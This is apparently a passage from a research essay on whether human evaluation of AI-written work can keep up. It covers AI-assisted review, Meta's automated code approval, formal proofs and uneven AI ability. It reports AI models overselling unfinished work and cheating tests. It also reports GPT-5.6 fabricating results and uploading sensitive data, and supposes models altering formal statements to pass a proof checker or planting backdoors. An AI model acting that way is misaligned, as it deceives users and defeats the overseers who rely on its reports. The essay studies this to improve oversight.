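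In July, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on an automated behaviour audit. The audit covers much more than overselling, including cooperation with misuse, so a better overall score does not show that the model reports unfinished work more honestly than earlier ones did.

OpenAI, by contrast, reported in its system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate of seriously unwanted behaviour at about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. This covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. A company that ran 4,000 similar tasks a day would have about ten such cases, and an invented result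 could be hard to find among the 4,000.

### Fixing what users notice

Developers lose customers if their models claim to have finished work that doesn't run. They also use these models for their own research, so false claims hurt their own work too. This gives them a strong reason to reduce overselling, and the fall in dishonest code summaries suggests that they can.

However, commercial pressure works through complaints and measurements, and both depend on somebody noticing the problem. A programmer who finds a missing feature can report it, but a manager may never find out that a persuasive market analysis was poor, in which case the developer won't hear about it. If developers fix mainly what people report, the remaining errors will again be mostly those that people miss.

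Greenblatt thinks the outcome depends on how developers fix the problem. They could collect better grades for the tasks that matter most to AI development, which are often fairly easy to check, but that might do little for strategy or the conceptual parts of safety research. They could instead find training methods whose effects carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, which he thinks would probably solve most of the problem as long as the models were not scheming. He expects the most visible problems to improve fairly quickly but is sceptical that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest.

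The results so far fit either possibility. An honest summary of failed tests is a good sign, but researchers can check that kind of summary against the test results. To find out whether the improvement carries over to work such as a literature review or a business plan, they would need to run a similar measurement there and give experts as long as they need to find what the summary left out.

### From research reports to formal proofs

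If this view is right, evaluation should fail first on long tasks that evaluators know mainly through the AI's own account, such as large software projects with vague requirements, data analysis and reports on experiments. It would also fail early on strategic advice, because evaluators often have only a persuasive argument to judge it by. Evaluation should stay reliable for longer on code that must pass thorough tests hidden from the AI, and longest on formally verified mathematics, because how convincing a proof sounds doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts it. Informal proofs would be at risk sooner, including some with errors that a mathematician would recognise immediately if shown the faulty line.

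A hurried reviewer would recognise such an error too, so researchers need another way to tell whether reviewers were misled or short of time. They could give reviewers work from the same model before and after training on approval, with similar tasks and the same time limit. If reviewers caught a much smaller share of the errors made after training, the work had become more misleading. Repeating the comparison with several times as many hours would show whether extra time could bring the share back up.

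The forecast would look wrong if specialists reviewing a current model caught errors equally well before and after such training, or if a few more hours of review brought their catch rate back to the level the use required. It would also lose much of its support if Greenblatt's more hopeful prediction came true by April 2027 and overselling had almost disappeared from both summaries of code and work that is hard to check.

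## The view that AI assistance keeps evaluators ahead

An engineer reading thousands of lines of AI-written code can overlook the one that exposes customers' passwords. If an AI assistant points to that line, the engineer can probably confirm the problem in a minute. People who hold this view think most checking can work this way. An assistant can do the reading when time is short, explain an unfamiliar step, run a test to get evidence, and point out what another AI's report left out. If assistants improve as fast as the systems they help to check, none of the four limits has to bind soon.

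A simple formula shows what this depends on. Let $a$ be the share of serious errors that the assistant points out, and $v$ the share of those that the evaluator accepts as real. Let $u$ be the share of the remaining errors that the evaluator finds anyway. The catch rate is

$$C = av + (1-a)u$$

Suppose an evaluator working alone finds 30% of errors. If an assistant points out 80% of the errors, and the evaluator accepts 90% of those and still finds 30% of the ones the assistant misses, the catch rate is 78%. If the assistant points out only 20%, the catch rate is 42%. If the evaluator is also reassured when the assistant flags nothing, and so finds only 10% of the errors it misses, the catch rate drops to 26%, which is worse than having no assistant.

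### Evaluation is easier than generation

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the main argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He claimed that judging work is easier than producing it across a wide range of activities. Football fans who could never play professionally can see which side is winning. Shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

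Leike accepted that research is hard to evaluate but thought the principle held there too. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while its reviewers might spend 12 hours on it between them. When two committees judged the same papers, they still agreed on whether to accept 77% of them. But NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree more than 60% of the time. Agreement between committees also doesn't show that either was right.

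In a February 2023 talk, Leike applied the same reasoning to the assistant. Finding faults in a piece of work is easier than producing it, so people should find the assistant's output easier to judge than the original work. A second assistant can help them judge it. If each round of checking takes a tenth of the effort of the one before, a 1,000-hour project needs 100 hours of checking by the first assistant, 10 by the second and one by a person. However, the person may never learn of an error that the first assistant overlooks.

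Leike did not expect this to work forever. He thought it only had to work long enough for people to supervise AI systems doing alignment research, which could then help with the harder problems.

### Where checking is easy

The claim is most convincing for tasks with a definite test. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers many years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Formal proofs are another example.

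Leike listed handwritten signatures as an exception, because signing your name is easy and recognising a forgery is hard. When he used the example again in another talk that year, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can check them. Cryptographers designed them to be easy to check, which suggests that people can sometimes make AI's work easier to evaluate by asking for it in a different form.

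*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the intuition that verification is easier comes from a biased sample of problems. Computer scientists think a lot about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and most believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But NP leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to verify, so it doesn't show whether a safety plan or an economic policy is easy to check.

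Leike also accepted that if people are afraid to run code because it may be malicious, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A malicious AI could also use a trick the evaluator has never heard of, such as planting a backdoor in a new model by controlling the random numbers in its training.

A more ordinary problem is a plan that leaves out something important. An evaluator can confirm an arithmetic error by looking at one line, but to confirm that nothing important is missing, they have to think of everything the plan should have included. Suppose a company's plan to move its factory never mentions that the new site floods. If an AI assistant raises the possibility of flooding, the board can check a map. But if the assistant raises nothing, the board learns little unless it knows how often the assistant overlooks such things.

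### Early critics

OpenAI's first results with such assistants were encouraging. In 2022, it trained a model to criticise summaries, and Leike reported that the critiques helped people find 50% more flaws. Leike, Wu and Yeh cautioned that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, so the result was weak evidence about work that people find hard to judge.

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code. People inserted mistakes into programs that ChatGPT had written, then wrote example feedback as if they had just discovered the mistakes. CriticGPT outperformed individual human reviewers. However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

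Researchers have since used critics to train models directly. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model learns only from relevant critiques that lead it to a correct revision. This filter makes an unreliable critic useful, but it requires a way to tell whether the revision is correct, which evaluators lack on hard-to-check tasks.

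### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI assistance on a task that AI already did better than typical human raters. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers was accurate. High-quality human raters had supplied the reference verdicts. The AI rater searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

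Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the human raters 71.3%, so using the human verdicts gave about 30 more correct verdicts than using the AI's.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6 |
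| AI alone | 87.7 |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere | 89.3 |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3 |

To find out what kind of help worked, Jain and colleagues gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output and left a tenth unaided. The only help that significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences was showing the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

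Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, a sign of over-reliance. Raters who saw only the evidence scored 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as unaided raters (61.5%). An explanation leads raters to the AI's conclusion even when that conclusion is wrong. With only a quotation, they have to draw their own conclusion, and the quotation may be sound even when the AI has misread it.

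The final gain of 3.6 points amounts to a reduction of nearly three in ten of the AI's errors. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

In a later round, the average unaided rater improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped on the sentences the AI was unsure about, and seeing the AI's full output made raters worse. So developers would have to keep changing the help they give as evaluators gain experience.

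### Wider tests in 2026

The gain was much smaller across a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected questions from nine sources on knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Dividing the questions between people and the model by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

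Xu and colleagues also had the AI split difficult questions into parts and give people the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve the detection of deception, probably because the AI had divided the conversations by topic and left out the question of whether anyone was being deceptive.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement but could not consistently use it. On 12.7% of all questions, their human committees were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

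Assisted committees were also less likely to correct the AI. Those that saw three suggested answers, each with a reason, were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted committees. When Gemini split the tasks into parts, committees were right on 21.8% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 36.2% without that help. These percentages are rough measures of $u$ in the formula, so $u$ was about two-fifths lower with assistance. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the assisted committees did better on questions the models got right. Shi and colleagues' records do not show that committees were assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

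Neither study tested the evidence-only help that worked for Jain and colleagues, although Shi and colleagues consider it a promising starting point. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) offers more support for changing the form of help. Participants had to identify the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. Some saw conventional explanations, while others had "evaluative" assistance, which is meant to help users weigh the options instead of recommending one. When the AI made a mistake, people with evaluative assistance were right 28 percentage points more often than those who saw conventional explanations.

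Experts also miss many of an assistant's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors planted in its output (51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives). The gap is modest, but it fits the idea that people find it harder to notice what an AI has missed than what it has wrongly reported.

### Work that fails in use

Another argument for optimism is that evaluators don't have to catch every error, because most work also gets tested in use. A program written to cheat its tests still won't do its job, and customers will complain. A company that follows bad marketing advice will notice that its sales haven't risen. People know about many cases of AI cheating because the work failed.

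This is a good argument about ordinary software, where failures are often quick, visible and easy to reverse, so evaluation can have a lower catch rate before release. It is much weaker for a bridge, which has to be safe before anyone drives across it, or for a safety assessment of a new AI system. It also assumes that people soon see the failure and can trace it to its cause, but a company may not discover for years that its software has been leaking data.

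### Leike's later essay and Pfau's reply

By January 2026, Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. He reported in *Alignment is not solved* that simple changes to training had made the company's models behave much better during 2025. But he wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced. For much of 2025, Anthropic's research on scalable oversight had concentrated on hard fuzzy tasks, where evaluators most need AI assistance, but the company had made little progress on them.

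Leike did not think this would necessarily prevent AI from automating alignment research, because researchers had found ways to score progress in many areas. To make up for poor judgement about which experiments are worthwhile, they could train models on examples of good research taste. They could also let models try many ideas, keep the interesting results, and have models replicate the best ones many times.

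In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had AI agents research ten common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best method improved results on safety tests more than ideas from experienced researchers did. It also made the model safer in a separate behavioural audit, so the agents had not merely learned to raise the original scores. This supports Leike's claim about measurable work but doesn't test the judgements that nobody knows how to score.

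Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute argued in a comment on Leike's essay that people can't isolate fuzzy judgements from the rest of research and check them separately. A model that writes a codebase makes dozens of these judgements, including what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 tests for deception and discards 30 transcripts as faulty. If the model under test was deceptive mainly in those 30, the conclusion is wrong even though all the code works. To catch this, a reviewer would have to question a decision that looked like routine data cleaning.

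Pfau also worried that the assisting models would share the errors. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do the research and check it, they may all overlook the same thing, and replicating an experiment many times would only repeat the mistake. In the formula, $a$ would be low for the errors the first model was most likely to make.

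Some of Shi and colleagues' results support this concern. Errors correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, and at 0.41 between people and a model. Some correlation is unavoidable because some questions are harder for everyone, but the difference suggests that a second AI is a less independent check than a person.

Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice recurring errors and change the agents' instructions. He also thought that most of the small judgements don't matter much. That may be true, but people would need to know in advance which ones matter, and discarding 30 transcripts out of 1,000 would probably not look important. Bowkis and colleagues, including Pfau, add that automated research could bring much more evidence into a single safety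 assessment, leaving more connections between studies for people to miss.

### Tests with each new generation

If this view is right, evaluators with AI assistants should catch at least as large a share of errors with each new generation of models, even as evaluators without assistants catch a smaller share. The view should hold best in code, factual claims and mathematics, where an assistant can produce a failing test, a quotation or the faulty step in a proof. Strategic advice is the hardest case, because the assistant and the evaluator may both miss what a plan leaves out.

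Each year, researchers could plant errors in work from the newest models and measure the share that evaluators catch with help from the newest assistants. The view would be wrong for that kind of work if this share fell below what the work's intended use requires, even though the assistants and the ways of presenting their help had improved.

Planted errors could make an assistant look better than it is, because the people who choose them may not think of the mistakes that models share. The test should therefore include errors that models made in real work and specialists found only later. If assistants found 80% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, that would support Pfau's objection. If assistants from other companies did much better on the real errors, developers could reduce the problem by using another company's model as the checker.

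Researchers should also compare assisted evaluators with the assistant working alone. If the evaluators never improved on its judgement, their evaluations might still be accurate, but they would be relying on the assistant instead of checking the work themselves.

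## Whether review time and expertise can be bought or automated

A company short of reviewers can hire more or buy software that does part of their work. If that succeeds, review time may be the first limit to bind, but it will not bind for long. The same is true of expertise if companies can train people quickly enough, or if software can check what only specialists could check before.

### Automatic approval at Meta

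Meta, the owner of Facebook, has the shortage that the time forecast predicts. In one year, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the changes that people submitted roughly doubled in length. Reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's response, a system called RADAR that can approve low-risk changes without a human reviewer. It works in five steps:

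1. Eligibility rules depend on who or what wrote the change. Meta's main coding agent follows stored instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. Its changes qualify only if the instructions behind them have caused no production incident (a failure in the live service) for 60 days, and people have rarely reversed or rejected the results. Human authors need enough experience and a role in dealing with failures. Some code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law, always goes to a human reviewer.
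2. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. For instructions with a good record, the safest 50% of changes qualify. The usual cut-off is 20% for other AI sources and 5% for people.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It approves the change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as added logging, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a possible logic error, rules the change out.
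4. The change must pass conventional automatic checks, such as tests.
5. An AI-written change that passes then joins the codebase after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Human authors can merge at once and get a review afterwards, or skip human review altogether if the change meets stricter criteria. Anything that fails a step goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, as many as 25,000 in a day, and merged 331,720 of them. The median change it reviewed spent 35% less time in review than changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time from submission to closing fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

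The most striking figure is that RADAR's changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. This mostly reflects which changes were eligible. As an example of what the risk score can do, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 changes cause an incident. The riskiest 10,000 then include 60 of these and the other 90,000 include 40, so the two incident rates are

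$$\frac{60}{10{,}000} = 0.6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{40}{90{,}000} \approx 0.044\%$$

The second group is 13.5 times as safe even before RADAR's AI reviewer reads anything. RADAR's cut-offs are stricter than this, and its rules also exclude instructions that have recently caused an incident, so selection could explain most of the factor of fifty. People reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, a much smaller advantage.

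Experts also examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That evidence is more relevant, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. To find out what the system misses, Meta could send a random tenth of the eligible changes to human reviewers and count the serious errors they find.

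It is also unclear how much reviewing time RADAR saves, because low-risk changes are probably the quickest to review. Suppose a reviewer receives six routine changes a day that take 5 minutes each and four difficult ones that take an hour each. Automating the routine ones would remove 60% of the changes but only about 11% of the reviewing time.

Sorting changes by risk may help more by telling reviewers where to look. In the first section's example, a reviewer read 40 of 100 changes at random, found 80% of the serious errors in those, and so caught 32% overall. With a risk score like the one in Adams and colleagues' example, the reviewer could read the 10 riskiest changes and 30 of the others. If the score works as well for serious errors as for incidents, the catch rate becomes

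$$\left(0.6 + \tfrac{30}{90} \times 0.4\right) \times 0.8 \approx 59\%$$

without any extra hours. Sorting also changes what would help next. Before it, extra hours would have helped far more than extra skill. After it, doubling the hours or making the reviewer flawless would each raise the catch rate to about 73%, so time is no longer clearly the binding limit.

### Reviewers who use AI and still fall behind

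RADAR removes some code changes from human review, but companies more often give reviewers an AI assistant and leave the decision to them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied the results at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026.

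Nearly all respondents had some experience of AI review, and 82% had used it themselves. Most users thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But 56% of respondents said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier. Respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

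The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. The survey therefore can't show how far behind these people would be without AI. But it suggests that an AI assistant isn't enough to end the shortage, because faster reviews don't help anyone catch up if the changes become longer and more numerous at the same rate.

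AI comments also create work. Among respondents, 54% said AI review missed important issues at least half the time, and 28% said its comments were difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% regularly worried that their own review was too shallow, which fits the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues measured among people who saw an AI's verdict.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern of faster but apparently less careful review in 1.02 million pull requests from 207 public GitHub projects. In many of the projects, reviews that AI agents started, or that involved several agents, reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone. Most combinations of people and AI also showed more warning signs of poor review, such as very long changes or missing context. These signs are only a rough guide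 to quality, since projects may have used agents for their longest changes, and the study did not count the errors that reviewers missed.

Newman and colleagues also asked which other measures had helped most. Five of the fourteen options show the pattern.

| Measure | Used it or saw it used (%) | Put it among the two most helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41 | 27 |
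| Authors explain what the change is for | 36 | 26 |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40 | 19 |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31 | 11 |
| The company offers training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12 | 10 |

The two most popular measures give work back to the code's author. Interviewees complained that authors submitted AI-written code they had not read, and one said of rushed colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". If AI saves an author three hours of writing, the company can ask the author to spend one of them checking the code. This is a cheap way to buy review time, and it resembles the shift of labour from coding to review that Chen and Stratton found. Adding reviewing hours was less popular, although companies had tried it fairly often. Few people had seen training tried, but almost as many chose it.

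These are opinions about what helps, and making review easier doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch more errors. An author's explanation can save a reviewer an hour of working out the code, but if an AI wrote the explanation, it could also persuade the reviewer that a faulty change is fine.

### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics and some software, a program can do part of the specialist's job. To verify a result formally, a person or an AI writes a precise statement and a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

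The checker settles whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement is what the author claimed. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim in the author's words, the artefact that the computer runs, and the verdict it returns. A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but it doesn't check whether the artefact matches the claim.

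Their own example is the claim that the largest value of

$$f(x) = x e^{-x}, \quad x \ge 0$$

is 0.37. The derivative, $(1-x)e^{-x}$, is zero at $x = 1$, where the function reaches its maximum of $1/e \approx 0.3679$. The claim is therefore false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is a rounded figure. Eigner and colleagues had an AI agent formalise both readings, and Lean refuted the first and proved the second. Both verdicts are correct, and the author still has to say which reading was intended.

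Real mismatches are harder to spot. Eigner and colleagues report that Bastounis and colleagues found several in the published Lean version of a 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In one, an estimate has $m+5$ derivatives in place of $m+4$. Such a mismatch doesn't make the theorem false, but it means Lean has checked a different statement from the one in the paper. If an AI keeps revising its work until Lean accepts it, Lean may accept it because the statement changed slightly rather than because the proof improved.

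Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful. Eigner and colleagues conclude that a person has to stay involved. The proof alone doesn't establish this, since people can't always tell either, and an AI might make fewer mistakes than they do. The better reason to keep a person involved is that some claims are ambiguous until their author decides what they mean.

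The expertise needed for the remaining check depends on the theorem's statement and hardly at all on the proof's length. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the computer-checked proof of that theorem runs to 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, so someone who knows school algebra and a little Lean could confirm that the formal statement matches it. Checking the statement of the Navier–Stokes result still takes a specialist who knows what counts as a smooth solution and which forces the theorem allows, but the specialist no longer has to follow the whole proof.

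Some invented figures show how this moves the limit. Suppose a specialist finds 30% of the serious errors in a set of AI-written papers. Of every 100 errors, 80 are faulty proof steps and 20 are formal statements that don't match the claim. A proof checker catches all 80, the specialist finds 6 of the other 20, and the catch rate rises from 30% to 86%. To raise it further, the specialist has to get better at spotting mismatched statements. If the AI learned to get past the checker by altering statements, and half the errors became mismatched statements, the catch rate would drop to 65%.

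These gains also require a formal version of each result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results had been formalized in Lean. Someone who can follow the argument still has to check the rest.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification of software used to take experts years, which ruled it out for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

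The project avoided much of the work of writing specifications by reusing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted existing tests into formal statements about every input up to a certain size, and Claude then proved them in about 180 million lines of proofs. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

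According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Within those bounds, the programs exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The limit to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a complete program on x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more widely used.

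Evaluators are limited more by the need to specify what software should do. "It never crashes" is a useful requirement for almost any library, so nobody had to work out what each of the 123 libraries was for. But a library could meet that requirement and still unpack a file into the wrong contents. To prove that the contents are right, somebody has to state what they should be. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard. That was possible because engineers had written the standard decades earlier, but most company software has no such document.

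### Training and hiring experts

When no program can check the work, a company can try to get more experts. Hiring them is faster than training them, but a new engineer still has to learn the company's systems, and specialists who change employers don't increase the total number. Training new specialists takes years, while models have improved greatly within one year.

Training people inside a company can take months, and it uses up the time of the experts who are already scarce. Suppose three engineers understand a payment system, and each can review 40 changes a week. Each spends a quarter of their time for six months teaching a colleague, so weekly capacity drops from 120 changes to 90 before it rises to 240. If 120 changes a week arrive at the start and the number grows by 10% a month, it reaches about 213 by the end, and the six reviewers can cope. At 20% a month it reaches about 358,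 and the team is further behind than when it started. (All these figures are invented.)

Reviewing code also trains people, though it seems to do so less than it used to. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that review now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed, and half thought it had become less valuable for learning new ways to code. One interviewee described being "just a pass through" to authors' language models. Opinions were split on whether review still helped people understand their own codebase, so the loss may be mostly in general skills.

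Short courses did little to help the medical reviewers in the planted-error trials. Writing down what experts know may help more, because both colleagues and AI tools can use the document. But an interviewee who had tried this found that agents sometimes treated a casual decision as a strict rule. A document also helps only with the problems its author thought to mention.

### From reading code to stating what it should do

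Money can relieve a shortage of review time more easily than a shortage of expertise. Meta can already let a machine approve many routine changes, and companies can have authors use the time AI saves them to check their own work. But easier review also makes it worthwhile to produce more code, so the shortage of time can return at a higher volume. This is least likely where automatic approval grows as fast as the amount of code, which so far means simple, low-risk changes. Money can replace only some kinds of expertise. Computing power can replace the ability to follow a proof, but people who know the subject still have to say what a proof or program should establish.

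Reviewers have already begun to move in that direction. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say the bottleneck in formal verification has likewise shifted from constructing proofs to writing specifications and models. They work for a company that does this work commercially, so they have a reason to emphasise the shift, but the 123-library project supports their claim.

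Software can help here too. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system at Meta, which uses a developer's conversation with a coding agent to infer what the developer wanted. It separately writes a plain description of what the finished code does, then scores how far the two differ. If the developer wanted to stop an application from hanging and the agent also rewrote the login page, the score would rise. On 118 test changes, the system's scores agreed closely with those of human annotators.

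That comparison can reveal that an agent did something the developer didn't ask for, but not that the developer asked for the wrong thing. Stating requirements is difficult even for people who do it carefully. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that one leading model had failed to solve consistently in a well-known coding benchmark. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the task description had serious faults. The sample overstates how common such faults are, because faulty tasks are hard to solve, but these faults occurred even though the benchmark's makers had good reason to get the tasks right.

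Some requirements will be easy to state once an engineer thinks of them, such as "No customer is ever charged twice." A proof checker could in principle confirm that a payment system satisfies that requirement. Nobody can state as precisely what will make customers like a checkout page. Even if the company could be certain the page's code was correct, it would have to wait for the sales figures to learn whether the page was any good.

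## Whether the order follows from where AI is strongest

In the same week, an online retailer may lack the time to review its payment code and the sales figures to judge its checkout page. The forecasts could therefore all be right, each about a different kind of work. Some people expect evaluators in every domain to meet the limits in the same order, while others expect the limit and its timing to vary by domain.

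One argument for a common order is that AI training works best where results are easy to check. AI should therefore become strong first in domains where evaluators could tell whether work is good if they had time to check it, and later in domains where ground truth is missing. This argument explains a good deal about code and mathematics but much less about advice.

### The jagged frontier

AI systems are far better at some tasks than at others that look no harder. This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier", a term from a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also deliberately included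 a business case that the model handled badly, though it did not look very different from the other tasks in advance. On that case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, still uses the phrase as a subtitle and describes where coding agents speed up the company's research and where they don't. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

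An AI agent's success can vary widely even among tasks that take humans about the same time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who had seen the agent succeed on ten of these tasks could therefore easily be wrong about how it would do on another.

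### How cheap checking makes AI strong

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A person or program must judge which attempts succeeded. If a program can test an answer in one second, one computer can test a million in less than 12 days. Arnal and colleagues recruited experts to grade business advice, and they needed about five hours for six answers, or 50 minutes each. At that rate, one expert would need more than 400 working years to grade a million answers.

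Carlsmith points out that easy checking helps developers even if they don't train on the results, because they can try different tools, instructions and training data, and keep what works. He also gives two reasons for AI's uneven ability that have little to do with checking. Some fields have few good examples to learn from, and AI tends to be better at tasks that developers have worked hard to improve. Developers write a lot of code themselves, so they would probably have worked hard on coding even if it had been harder to check.

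According to this argument, engineers reviewing AI-written code lack time rather than evidence, because they can run the code. But if a program could check everything that mattered, no engineer would need to review it. Time therefore runs short only where automatic checks are good enough to train on but too weak to replace a reviewer. Coding fits this description well, because tests can show whether a program gives the right outputs but not whether it solves the right problem or will be easy to maintain. A formally verified proof fits less well, because the reviewer only has to read the statement being proved.

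Carlsmith takes some comfort in the idea that when people can't judge work in a field, the field is also slower to automate, and companies that want to sell AI there have a reason to find better ways of judging it. But he thinks research that makes AI more capable may be easier to evaluate than research that makes it safe, so AI could speed up capabilities research well before anybody can trust it with safety research.

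### Advice that people use before they can check it

People give an AI jobs before it becomes good at them. A language model learns to write fluent advice from training text and from people's preferences between answers, and neither requires anyone to know whether the advice worked. Years ago, in an experiment by Otis and colleagues, Kenyan shop owners were asking GPT-4 about prices and advertising.

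Arnal and colleagues scored models' answers on five qualities. The models did worst on reasoning and better on communication and knowledge of local rules and customs. An executive who asked a question and judged the answer by how well it read would overrate it.

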